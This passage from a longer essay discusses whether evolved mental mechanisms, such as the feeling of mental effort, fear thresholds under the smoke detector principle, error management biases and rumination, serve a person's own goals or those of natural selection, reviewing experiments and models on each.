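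In reply, Stanovich and West cited evidence that damage to different parts of the frontal lobes affects overriding and emotional guidance separately, though they admitted the data were not yet definitive. They also agreed that practice can make learned rules automatic. A statistics teacher may find the axioms of probability so obvious that she can't understand why her students struggle. Her response is now Type 1, but it came from years of deliberate study and serves her own purposes. Speed is therefore a poor guide to whose goals a response serves. Genes and persons could have different interests even if all thinking worked the same way, so the argument about replicators and vehicles does not need two types of processing. Only the further claim that one type tends to serve genes and the other persons depends on the division.

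### Whether slow thinking is any freer

Type 2 processing evolved too. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2000) ask how it could be an adaptation if its main function is not to serve fitness. They note that selection tends to use up genetic variation in useful traits, yet genes account for much of the variation in IQ. They suggest that a basic capacity for Type 2 processing helped early humans to reproduce by solving new problems. On their account, exceptionally clever people then produced ideas that benefited everyone, so they did not leave more descendants than their neighbours.

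Stanovich and West answer with an imaginary graph that plots how well a behaviour serves the person against how well it serves her genes. They suppose a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Even if selection leaves only behaviours that serve the genes very well, those behaviours will still vary in how well they serve the person. This shows that Type 2 processing could have evolved and still serve people in ways that do not help their genes, but not that it favours people when the two conflict.

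MacDonald and Geary raise a difficulty here. They think highly intelligent people pursue the same basic goals as everyone else, including social status, but can do so in a wider range of circumstances. A person might use careful reasoning to override an angry impulse at work because she wants a promotion, and want the promotion because status helped her ancestors reproduce. She is freer to choose how she pursues her goals, but selection may have produced those goals as much as it produced the impulse.

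Stanovich responds that people can examine their ends as well. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he looks back on the book and emphasises the ability to represent a goal without adopting it and to reason hypothetically about whether to have it. But people can only judge goals by other goals. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018) points out that this makes the process recursive, and says it is unclear what Stanovich means by the "rational integration" that should result. The problem resembles the regress of deciding how to decide, but with goals instead of methods. People can revise a particular goal without finding one that selection did not influence, so Type 2 processing gives them some independence, though less than "rebellion" suggests.

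Culture can also work against them. Stanovich applies the same argument to memes, Dawkins's term for ideas and habits that pass from person to person. Because memes are copied, cultural transmission is also an outer optimizer, one that selects ideas by how well they spread. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia*, a review of the book, notes that a meme for martyrdom can spread while a gene for sterility would die out, because a meme does not need its carrier to live long enough to have children.

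Scattered Thoughts uses a similar case to show that the conflict is not simply between Type 1 and Type 2. A suicide bomber's fear of death is automatic and would protect him, but he may have considered the belief that overrides it and be able to defend it. Stanovich recommends examining memes as critically as genetic impulses. But people learn most of their methods for doing so from others, and those methods may also have spread for reasons other than the good they do.

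## Why mental effort feels unpleasant

Overriding an automatic response takes mental effort, and effort usually feels unpleasant. A student halfway through a hard problem may want to stop even though nothing hurts and she could easily go on. The feeling makes another step of thought less attractive, so it may be how people experience a penalty on thinking. If so, it matters what the feeling measures and whether the student would accept that measure as her own.

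### What else the mind could be doing

According to older resource accounts of self-control, hard mental work draws on a limited supply of energy, such as glucose, and performance suffers as the supply runs low. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed an alternative in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*. Some mental processes, especially the executive functions used to direct attention and hold information in mind, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of their next-best use. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that the mind estimates this cost together with the benefits of the present task, and that people experience the result as effort. The feeling leads them to withdraw some of these processes from the task, and their performance declines.

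The next-best use can be something other than work. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity under simulated workday conditions, explains that daydreaming has a special place in the model because it is instantly rewarding and people can do it at any moment. An easy memory task leaves more room for daydreaming than a hard one, so the hard one has a higher opportunity cost. The model also accounts for fatigue. If the reward for a task is fixed, the balance between cost and reward worsens as the task goes on, and people put less effort into it.

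Both theories predict that performance will decline, but one implies that the person needs to replenish their fuel, while the other implies that performance should recover when the task offers a larger reward. Recovery after a larger reward doesn't clearly separate the theories, since a person with a dwindling supply might also save it for more rewarding tasks. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats the two explanations as compatible. It adds limits on how much the brain can process at once and a gradual weakening of the processing units that do effortful work.

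If thinking uses up fuel, the feeling tracks how much is used, which doesn't depend on what a person wants. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, the feeling tracks an opportunity cost, which depends on how much the alternatives are worth. Ten minutes of daydreaming may be worth more by one standard than by another, so their account leaves more room for a conflict of goals.

### The expected value of control

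Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, include the cost of effort in a formula. Cognitive control means the processes that keep someone working towards a goal despite distractions and habits. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word GREEN printed in another colour and have to name the colour of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. The brain must settle which task to support and how strongly, and Shenhav and colleagues call that combination a control signal. Its expected value is

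EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state covers the person's surroundings as well as internal factors such as her motivation. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, such as a correct answer or an error. An outcome's value also depends on what the person can do next:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (highest EVC available after that outcome)

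where γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Shenhav and colleagues assume that the cost rises with the strength of the signal. The best signal is the one with the highest EVC.

The numbers below are invented, and they ignore future rewards. An error is worth nothing.

| Strength of control | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | EVC if a correct answer is worth 10 | EVC if it is worth 40 |
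|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 1 | 5.0 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 3 | **5.5** | 31 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 6 | 3.5 | **32** |

A larger reward makes stronger control worthwhile. If all the costs doubled, weak control would be best for the smaller reward and medium control for the larger one.

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, estimates these values and selects the signal. People would then have no need to deliberate about how hard to think, which is one way to end the regress. But the formula works whatever the source of the cost. Shenhav and colleagues infer from people's avoidance of effort that it has an intrinsic cost, while Kurzban and colleagues try to explain why it has one.

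### What people give up to avoid thinking

In 2010 the psychologist Wouter Kool and colleagues published demand-selection experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that require different amounts of mental work. According to Gheza, Kool and Pourtois (2023), in *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort*, people preferred the less demanding option even when both took the same time and were equally likely to lead to errors. They did so whether the extra demand came from switching between tasks or from a greater load on short-term memory. A wish to finish sooner or avoid mistakes would not explain these choices.

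Other researchers measure how much money people will forgo to avoid mental effort. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) had 100 students practise an easy task, judging whether a letter was nearer to A or Z, and a harder one, judging whether a number was prime. They then offered each student €2 for another block of the hard task or €1 for the easy one. The offer for the easy task fell whenever the student chose it and rose whenever she did not. After six choices, the difference between €2 and the offer for the easy task was the amount she would give up to avoid the hard one. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used a similar method in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* and found that the subjective cost varied with the difficulty of the task, the size of the reward, and people's age and general inclination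 to engage in thinking.

In Dreisbach and Jurczyk's study, students switched to the harder task more often when the reward on offer had just increased. The reward depended on how well they performed, not on which task they chose, so they may not simply have accepted more effort for more reward. Dreisbach and Jurczyk mention another possible explanation, that an unexpected increase makes it easier for a new task to enter working memory.

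Gheza and colleagues also asked people how they felt. Participants picked one of four doors for a chance to win a few cents. If they lost, they had to earn the money by doing mental arithmetic, which a cue at the start had told them would be easy or hard. When the arithmetic was hard, they felt better about winning and worse about losing. The relief at avoiding it was smaller in people with a high need for cognition, a tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. Gheza and colleagues leave open whether such people mind effort less or get more out of it.

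They also designed the trials so that easy and hard arithmetic took about the same time, and concluded that the two had the same opportunity cost. But on Kurzban and colleagues' model, hard arithmetic prevents more daydreaming than easy arithmetic does in the same few seconds, so the relief could still come from a difference in opportunity cost.

### Ratings of effort and frustration

People might avoid effort without finding it unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) studied the feeling itself by combining data on 358 tasks from 170 samples, totaling 4,670 people. The tasks ranged from sorting pictures on a computer to flight simulations and real surgery. Every study used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its effort question is usually "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?"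 The paper measured negative feelings with the frustration question, which asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person was.

On a scale from 0 to 100, each additional point of effort went with 0.85 points more frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Average frustration was only 34.6, so most of the tasks were not very unpleasant. This slope compares average ratings across tasks, so it does not show that a person becomes more frustrated as she tries harder, although David and colleagues cite earlier studies that do show this.

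David and colleagues examined 15 features of the tasks and participants that might have changed how strongly mental effort was linked to unpleasant feelings. Feedback, variety and freedom to decide how to do the task made no detectable difference. Only the continent did, as the link was weaker in studies from Asia. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive. In their view, people who play chess for fun enjoy winning and improving enough to make up for the effort.

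Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) reply in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that the conclusion is premature. They argue that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensively people think. The question's wording supports them. Someone who keeps failing at a puzzle will probably say she had to work hard, and she will be frustrated, but she may not have thought more intensively than someone absorbed in a puzzle that is going well. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that when people start thinking of their own accord, more effort goes with fewer negative feelings, and Grund and colleagues doubt that the data include such thinking. David and colleagues did compare tasks that allowed more and less freedom, but choosing a route in a driving simulator is very different from choosing what to think about.

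David and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Most participants received the same payment however demanding their task was, so those with harder tasks may have resented being underpaid. People may also have felt frustrated first and then inferred that the task must have taken effort.

*Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment with a demanding memory task in which feelings of effort and discomfort differed to some extent. Changes in the two were correlated at 0.46, but effort ratings tended to fall during the task while discomfort rose. Only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. If one of these feelings deters people from mental effort, discomfort is the better candidate, at least for decisions about doing the same thing again.

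### Too little to think about

People sometimes choose mental effort over doing nothing, which they would not do if they wanted only to minimize effort. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, had psychology students choose between two of three options at a time. Students could add 1 to each of four digits shown in succession, add 3 to each, which was harder, or sit for ten seconds in front of the words "do nothing". No choice could shorten the experiment. Students picked adding 3 more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1.

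Some students took part online, while others sat alone in a laboratory room after handing over their phones. The odds of choosing the harder option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory. The opportunity-cost model predicts such a difference, because students who concentrate at home give up more interesting alternatives. But Embrey and colleagues did not assign students to the two settings at random, and they ran the laboratory version later, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

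The students' ratings fit the opportunity-cost model less well. In the laboratory, they rated adding 3 as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1. Their choices suggest that they found doing nothing less attractive than adding 1, so under the model, adding 3 should have felt easier when the alternative was doing nothing. Perhaps any task seems demanding compared with doing nothing. The students' accuracy also did not change with the alternative, so there was no sign that they put in less effort when they had something better to do.

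Boredom complicates the idea of a single penalty on thinking. Embrey and colleagues describe Agrawal and colleagues' proposal that the sense of effort signals that rest has become more valuable than continuing, while boredom signals that something more fruitful may be available. Thinking too little would then feel unpleasant, as would thinking too much. The novelty reward that kept Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird searching for worms had a similar effect, since it made staying in one place unrewarding.

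### Effort as resistance

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject the idea that felt effort is a signal of cost. They first argue that no single kind of cost fits all the cases. Suppose reading a difficult book is worth 10 to someone and watching television is worth 5. The reading feels effortful at first, but the effort disappears when the book becomes gripping and its value rises to 15. Television is still worth 5, so the effort must have depended on how the two compared. But someone cycling up a steep hill to a party still feels effort after she hears that Beyoncé has arrived, however much that improves the party. Here the effort seems to depend on the absolute cost of the climb.

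Their second objection is that many costs produce no feeling of effort, so a theory of effort as cost has to explain why only some do. A child who watches television instead of doing her homework risks a rebuke from her teacher and may fall behind in the subject, but watching still feels effortless. Doing the homework feels effortful when it means missing a good episode.

Holton and Holton propose that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as frustration, fatigue or pain, that prompts them to do something else. Someone who slams her laptop shut after two hours of trying to repair it is still frustrated, but she no longer feels effort because she has stopped resisting.

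Holton and Holton first object that mental and physical effort may not separate neatly, and a headache during a day of errands is a fair example of a mixture. This objection weakens theories that treat the two alike more than it weakens a theory of mental effort alone. Their second objection is harder to answer and bears directly on whose goals the feeling serves. In their example, a child feels the loss of a television episode as effort but not the loss of her progress at school, though she may care more about her progress. This is an everyday observation, not an experimental result. The proposal about resistance also doesn't explain what determines how strong the frustration and fatigue are.

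### Who set the price

The experiments show that people usually avoid mental effort, that they tend to be more frustrated by tasks they rate as effortful, and that their willingness to make an effort depends on the alternatives. The claim that the unpleasantness of mental effort tracks what helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than what they want now, goes much further. None of these experiments measured reproductive success or compared the unpleasantness with what participants hoped to gain from thinking.

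The unpleasantness of mental effort could be inherited in at least two ways. Natural selection might have produced only the procedure that compares the present task with the next-best use of the mind. If the values in that comparison come from a person's own desires and experience, the feeling can serve her well even though she did not choose the procedure. Selection might also have fixed some of the values, as it fixes the taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. A student revising for an exam might then find it hard to ignore gossip in the next room because news about friends and rivals once affected people's chances of reproducing. If her phone distracts her instead, the cause may be that the world has changed, which would not in itself mean that her goals differ from what selection favored.

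The unpleasantness of effort could also be learned. According to the theory of learned industriousness, effort itself becomes rewarding when it has often led to rewards. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for a reward and five others had to run only once. Later, the rats that had worked harder put more effort into pressing a lever. The groups were tiny, the work was physical, and the experiment, like most research on the theory, measured behaviour rather than how effort felt.

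David and colleagues looked for signs of such learning in their own data. They reasoned that people with more education, work experience or training for the task had probably been rewarded more for thinking, and should mind it less. They found no evidence of this, which slightly favours the view that the dislike of mental effort is inherited. But the result for education was imprecise, with a confidence interval for the difference in slope from −0.33 to 0.61, wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. Work experience was known for only 58 tasks. The weaker link between effort and unpleasantness in Asia suggests that learning does play a role. Long hours of schoolwork might explain it, though David and colleagues note that words such as "effort" and "annoyed" may have different connotations in translation.

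A better test would follow a group of people for several months while rewarding some of them for effort. If the unpleasantness is learned, effort should become less unpleasant for the rewarded people, even on similar tasks that were never rewarded, and more unpleasant again when the rewards stop. If it is inherited, it should appear in children before they start school and in societies with very different attitudes to hard work. Rewards might then persuade people to put up with effort, but the effort would feel much the same. As David and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether effort has become less unpleasant or the reward more enjoyable. Learning and inheritance can also combine, since people may learn to find effort unpleasant through an inherited system that determines what counts as a reward.

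Researchers could learn whether the unpleasantness of mental effort is inherited or learned and still not know whose goals it serves. If a child learned it from school grades, it may suit her school better than it suits her, while an inherited feeling may suit her perfectly well. To test whether the feeling matches people's own values, researchers could ask them how worthwhile they consider various activities, and then have them do the same arithmetic while giving up different ones. If someone considers an hour with friends and an hour of piano practice equally worthwhile, but arithmetic feels much harder when it keeps her from her friends, the feeling would reflect a value that she does not endorse on reflection. To attribute the extra weight on company to evolution, researchers would still have to show that it helped her ancestors to reproduce, and that she had not simply learned it from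 a childhood in which friends were more fun than the piano.

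## False alarms in evolved vigilance

Mental effort mainly affects when people stop thinking about something, while fear often determines what they think about. Someone reading in bed who hears a noise downstairs will probably stop reading and listen, even though such noises are nearly always harmless. The rule for when a noise deserves attention is part of her deliberation policy, and she did not choose it. This rule is easier to analyse than effort because she can make only two errors, reacting to a harmless noise or ignoring a real danger.

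### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), works out when an animal should react. Suppose it hears a noise that may come from a predator. Fleeing costs c whether or not a predator is there. Staying costs nothing if the noise is harmless, but if there is a predator, the animal suffers a loss L that it could have averted by fleeing. If the probability of a predator is p, staying costs pL on average. The animal should therefore flee whenever pL is greater than c, or

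p > c/L

If fleeing prevents only part of the harm, L is just that part. The animal does not have to calculate any of this as long as its nervous system reacts at about the right level of noise.

In Nesse's illustration, fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack does damage equivalent to 300,000. The animal should therefore flee when there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a noise comes from a predator. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights will be false alarms on average. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people tolerate alarms from burnt toast so that the detector will also go off in a fire.

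Louder noises are more likely to come from predators, so the overall share of false alarms is lower than 999 in 1,000. Nesse estimates this share with signal detection theory, which describes how to tell signals from noise when the two overlap. In one of his cases, a tenth of all cues come from danger, and these average two standard deviations stronger than the harmless ones. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as harmful as responding, the best threshold catches 99.96% of dangers but also triggers a response to about 91% of harmless cues, so 89% of all responses are false alarms. If the average difference is four standard deviations instead, 65% of responses are still false alarms.

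A similar argument applies to responses that vary in strength, such as fever or pain. In Nesse's example of a graded defence, a response that is three units too weak adds about five times as much to the total harm as one that is three units too strong. If the body cannot hit the best level exactly, it is safer to aim a little high. Aiming a little low is safer when too much of a defence is dangerous, as when a high fever causes seizures.

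### Alarms that pay only in fitness

Nesse measures harm by its effect on reproduction. Distress counts only if it changes what the animal does or damages its body, but a person may mind it for its own sake. Suppose that responding to a signal reduces fitness by 1 and averts a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. Responding then improves expected fitness whenever the chance of danger is above 0.001. The person agrees about the loss, but she also counts the fright and the ruined evening, so she puts the harm of responding at 20, and her threshold is 0.02. When the chance of danger is 0.01, responding averts an expected loss of 10, which is more than the harm to her fitness but less than the harm she counts. Every signal that puts the chance of danger between 0.001 and 0.02 therefore sets off an alarm that improves her expected fitness but isn't worth it to her.

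The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 cues like those in Nesse's case, 900 of them harmless and 100 dangerous.

| Policy | False alarms | Dangers missed | Total cost in fitness | Total cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited threshold (0.001) | 821 | 0.04 | 960 | 18,460 |
| Her own threshold (0.02) | 395 | 3.2 | 3,730 | 13,080 |
| No alarm at all | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

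With her own threshold, she would avoid more than half of the false alarms and reduce her total losses by nearly 30%, but she would miss about three real dangers instead of almost none.

Inherited vigilance may also be too low for a person's own goals, though the distress of false alarms makes the opposite error easier to notice. A woman past the age of having children may value her life as much as ever, while her death would now do less damage to her fitness. If she put the loss of her life at 20,000 and the response at 20, her threshold would again be 0.001. If she put the loss higher, she would want to be more vigilant than selection made her.

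Nobody knows how many real alarms fall between the two thresholds. Nesse looked for data on the distributions of signals and noise for any biological defence and found none. The most familiar examples of useless fear are poor evidence of a conflict with fitness. City dwellers who are terrified of snakes almost never meet one, and most panic attacks occur when there is nothing to escape from. If dangers have become rarer since the threshold evolved, these alarms are wasteful by either standard.

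### From alarms to beliefs about other people

Error management theory extends the argument from bodily defences to judgement. Haselton and Buss propose in *Error Management Theory* (2000) that when one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one, even if this led to more mistakes overall. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle give the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in a place with nine sticks for every snake. If mistaking a snake for a stick is 50 times as bad as the reverse, the animal should treat the object as a snake even when its appearance is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake.

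Haselton and Buss applied the theory to courtship. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested lost some time, while one who missed her interest lost a chance to reproduce. They therefore expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest, which earlier studies had suggested. They also made the new prediction that women would underestimate men's commitment. A woman who wrongly believed a man was committed to her might have to raise a child alone, whereas one who was too sceptical might simply get more proof of his devotion.

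In Haselton and Buss's first study, 217 students rated statements such as the claim that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. On a scale from 1 to 7, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52, and men rated it at 3.96. The questions were rather leading and always came in the same order, so Haselton and Buss ran a second study with 289 students. These students imagined someone they had dated a few times doing 15 things, such as holding hands or buying expensive jewelry, and rated how much interest in commitment and sex each would indicate on a scale from −3 to 3. They also rated what their own interest would be if they did the same things. Women put men's interest in commitment at 1.21, while men put their own at 1.65. Men put women's sexual interest at 1.02, while women put their own at 0.13.

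These differences fit the theory, but part of them may come from the self-reports, because women may understate their sexual interest to protect their reputations and men may overstate their commitment. To reduce this bias, Haselton and Buss also asked students about other members of their own sex. Men's estimates of women's sexual interest were still higher than women's estimates of other women, and women's estimates of men's commitment were still lower than men's estimates of other men, but these gaps were much smaller.

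The results for siblings are harder to interpret. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would see less sexual interest in their sisters than in other women, since there was no reproductive opportunity to miss. Men did rate their sisters lower, at −1.03 compared with 0.02 for other women. But women's ratings fell further, from 1.37 for other men to −0.50 for their brothers, although the study had found little sign that women overestimated men's interest. Perhaps both men and women prefer not to think of their siblings sexually.

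Later work has supported the findings more clearly than the explanation. When a related survey about real events was repeated with 308 Norwegian students, women reported that men had overestimated their sexual interest far more often than underestimated it. Men reported only a small difference. Women's scepticism about commitment seems to depend on the situation, since other researchers found that it disappeared when a partner's behaviour showed he was willing to commit. In one study in *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, men overestimated women's romantic interest and women underestimated men's, but only in some pairs. People's own interest strongly predicted their errors.

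That last result suggests a simpler explanation, projection, in which people judge others' desires by their own. Projection cannot fully explain the results, because the women in Haselton and Buss's second study reported little sexual interest and still rated men's interest slightly higher than men did. But if it explains much of the men's error, less remains to be explained by a history of reproductive losses.

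### Cautious action or false belief

Even if the costs were as unequal as the theory supposes, they might not explain a false belief. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) imagine that George Clooney will approach a woman if he thinks there is more than a 1% chance that she will be receptive. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and 98% of them will slap him. His behaviour looks overconfident, but his beliefs are correct. Ordinary decision theory already explains why unequal costs lead him to take the risk.

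McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, anyone who runs from a stick believes it is a snake. But a person can think that the object is almost certainly a stick and still step back. To explain a belief that goes beyond the evidence, the theory must also assume that something prevented selection from producing accurate beliefs together with cautious behaviour. When an object is approaching, for example, it is best to estimate its arrival correctly and get ready early. Estimates that err on the early side are better only if accurate ones are unavailable.

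Suppose a woman hears a noise downstairs. The real chance of danger is 0.01, and her own goals justify checking only if the chance is at least 0.02. If she has inherited only a low threshold for alarm, she may feel uneasy, but she can tell herself that it is probably the wind and go back to her book. But if she has inherited a tendency to believe that the chance is 0.1, even careful reasoning about what she wants will send her downstairs. A biased belief can thus make her serve the outer criterion while she thinks she is following her own goals.

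Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error* (2013), reply that there are several reasons to expect such constraints. People rarely have accurate information about how likely their mistakes are or how harmful they would be, and combining that information would take a lot of mental work. A biased belief might also have been easier for the brain to produce, allowed faster reactions, or required fewer changes to existing mechanisms. Selection also works through small improvements, so it can settle on a biased belief that is better than its near alternatives and never reach a superior design if the steps in between would have reduced fitness.

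These are reasonable possibilities, but each would need evidence in the particular case. One kind of constraint is that better performance in one domain makes performance worse in others. McKay and Efferson point out that this is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychologists' usual view that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, since selection could then improve each one separately. A biased belief is also not the only easy solution. If selection can adjust fears as easily as Samuelson and Swinkels suggest, there is less need for false beliefs. Johnson and colleagues think that most if not all psychological biases could fit the theory, because two errors are almost never equally harmful. That makes it important to predict the direction of a bias in advance, as Haselton and Buss did with commitment.

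Experiments can distinguish a false belief from caution if both errors cost the same and acting on the false belief loses money. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order, and paying them for each correct prediction. If the first two are hits, the chance that the next is also a hit is 48 in 98, so they should bet on a miss. Someone who keeps betting that streaks will continue must have a false belief, because neither error costs more than the other.

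For sexual interest, the best evidence they cite is a 1982 study in which hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did. Both groups watched the same conversation and neither was deciding whether to approach her, so caution about missed opportunities does not easily explain the difference. At least one group was probably wrong, though McKay and Efferson note that men and women may have had experiences that justified different expectations. Selection might also favour false beliefs for other reasons, such as helping people deceive others, but that explanation does not depend on one error being more harmful than the other.

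### Learning to be afraid and never finding out

The smoke detector principle explains why everyone has false alarms, but not why some people have far more than others. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) offers an explanation based on learning. In its model, a fox encounters a series of burrows, each containing either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. A quarter of the burrows contain badgers in a good environment, and three quarters do in a bad one. The two environments are equally likely, and the fox can find out which it is in only by digging. It also has a 5% chance of dying between burrows, so later rewards count for slightly less.

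Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best rule. After one badger, the fox should put the chance of a bad environment at 75%. It will then lose 0.25 on average at the next burrow, but it should dig anyway, because if the environment is good, it can profit from many more burrows. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the chance of a bad environment is 90% and it should stop. From then on it avoids burrows and learns nothing more about them, so its estimate never changes.

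In a good environment, about one fox in nine will eventually fall two badgers behind. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes there wrongly believed that the environment was probably bad. Only 0.2% of the foxes in a bad environment made the opposite mistake, because an overconfident fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers. A fox that considered only the next burrow would do even worse. If it dug at all, it would give up once it was one badger behind, which would eventually happen to about a third of foxes in a good environment.

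The result is less extreme when the fox can listen before it digs. In a second version of the model, badgers are much louder than rabbits in a good environment but only slightly louder in a bad one, and meeting a badger reduces the fox's payoff by 19. A fox that has been unlucky with moderately noisy burrows starts to avoid them, so it doesn't discover that most of them are safe. It still learns a little from listening, so it may eventually correct the mistake. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of the foxes in a good environment were too fearful, while 4.5% of those in a bad environment were not fearful enough.

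In the first model, over-anxious foxes pass up burrows that would be worth 0.5 each on average. Their fear therefore lowers both their fitness and their success in finding food, so the two criteria don't diverge here. Selection still favours the rule that produces this fear, because under any more optimistic rule, foxes in bad environments would lose more than foxes in good ones would gain. Similarly, a person with an anxiety disorder could have an excellent policy for learning about danger but have been unlucky early in life.

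The model fits the success of exposure therapy, in which patients stay in contact with the thing they fear until the fear subsides. A fox forced to dig would discover its mistake. Nesse reports that exposures of many minutes to hours reliably cure simple phobias, though brief ones do not work. But the model is a fable about foxes, and it leaves out both the prolonged worry that can follow an alarm and anxiety that causes the failure it anticipates, as when a nervous student does badly in an exam. Nesse describes a different vicious circle in panic disorder, in which people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, and this lowers their threshold and makes another attack more likely. If they then stay at home for weeks, they also lose the chance to learn that going out is safe.

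### Switching alarms off

In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, on his website, Nesse calls the large number of false alarms "normal and optimal, albeit terribly distressing". They are optimal for fitness, but that is no reason for a patient to put up with them. Most responses are unnecessary when they occur, so doctors can often block them safely. Nesse thinks life is vastly better now that doctors can usually control pain, vomiting and anxiety.

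The same reasoning explains why blocking a defence is sometimes disastrous. Codeine can suppress a cough that was keeping the lungs clear, and the patient may get pneumonia. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster, and that people born unable to feel pain usually die young. Even after many safe prescriptions, the next one may do harm, because the rare response that matters would feel much like the others. In the invented example, the woman would gain from raising her threshold to 0.02, but a drug that silenced every alarm would result in a loss of 100,000 instead of 18,460, far more than her oversensitive alarm causes.

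Doctors therefore cannot tell from the principle which response to block. Nesse warns against what he calls the clinician's illusion, the tendency to see a defence as the problem because blocking it rarely does harm. But he also thinks it wrong to withhold treatment because of a simplified theory that defences are always useful. He argues that doctors need evidence about particular defences. When he wrote in 2005, they knew not to give antidiarrhoeal drugs for Shigella infections, but not whether to avoid them for ordinary traveller's diarrhoea. They also knew that blocking fever only slightly prolonged chickenpox, but did not know what it did in influenza.

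## Rumination and worry

Rumination is repeated thought about one's own distress and its causes, as when someone lies awake asking why a friendship ended and what that implies about her. Worry is repeated thought about harm that might come. The dislike of mental effort can make people think too little, but in rumination and worry, an inherited deliberation policy seems to keep people thinking long after they want to stop. However, people who ruminate often believe it gives them insight, and if they are right, the extra thought may be worth having.

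### Low mood as an aid to analysis

Andrews and Thomson (2009) argue in *The bright side of being blue* that depression evolved because it kept people's minds on problems too complicated to solve quickly. They call this the analytical rumination hypothesis. One of their examples is a woman with young children who discovers her husband is having an affair. She can tolerate it and lose some of his time and support, or confront him and risk being left. To choose well, she has to examine each option separately and consider how several people will respond.

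The hypothesis consists of four claims. Complex problems that mattered for fitness trigger low mood. Low mood protects analysis from interruption by making thoughts of the problem hard to suppress and by making food, sex and company less appealing. Over evolutionary time, the resulting rumination often helped people solve the problem that had triggered it. Depressed people do badly on laboratory tasks because they are thinking about something else. Andrews and Thomson compare depression to fever, which also impairs people while it helps them.

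The fourth claim has fairly good support. In one experiment, clinically depressed people were worse than others at producing random numbers, but the difference disappeared after they spent five minutes thinking about a large black umbrella. This suggests that they had the ability but were attending to something else. It does not show that they were making progress on their own problems.

Andrews and Thomson knew of only one experiment on whether sadness helps with the problem that caused it. Finance and economics students traded German marks and Swiss francs in a simulated market. The experimenters faked the first result, which showed some students a large loss, some that they had broken even, and some a large profit. The students saddened by their loss then picked the right currency most often, but they invested so cautiously that students in a neutral mood made more money.

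The evidence from social dilemmas is also less favourable than it first appears. In a 60-round game, two players could each cooperate or defect, and one always chose after seeing the other's move. When mildly depressed players met non-depressed ones, the depressed players averaged 97.4 points and their partners 61.2. Andrews and Thomson conclude that depressed people adapt better to their position. But pairs with no depressed player averaged 115.9 points each. Against non-depressed partners, depressed players who moved second defected more often and scored 55.0, less than half the 119.7 that non-depressed players scored in the same position. There were only ten pairs of each type, and they played for points, not money.

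### Ruminating on instruction

The psychologists Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Sonja Lyubomirsky took the opposite view, that rumination worsens low mood and interferes with solving problems. In their experiments, people spent about eight minutes either ruminating or distracting themselves. *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity*, which used a version of the method, gives typical instructions. One group was asked to analyse the causes and meaning of things like the way they react, and the other to imagine an umbrella or a classroom.

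Lyubomirsky, Kasri and Zehm (2003) report that rumination in a depressed mood appears to interfere with solving complex and interpersonal problems. In their own three studies, mildly depressed students understood what they read less well than other students. Distraction removed the difference and rumination increased it. Andrews and Thomson accept these results but explain them by their fourth claim, since a student who is thinking about her own life has less attention for a text. They add that no study had shown depressed people to be worse at solving the problems that made them depressed. This objection is fair, but it also means that the experiments don't support their third claim.

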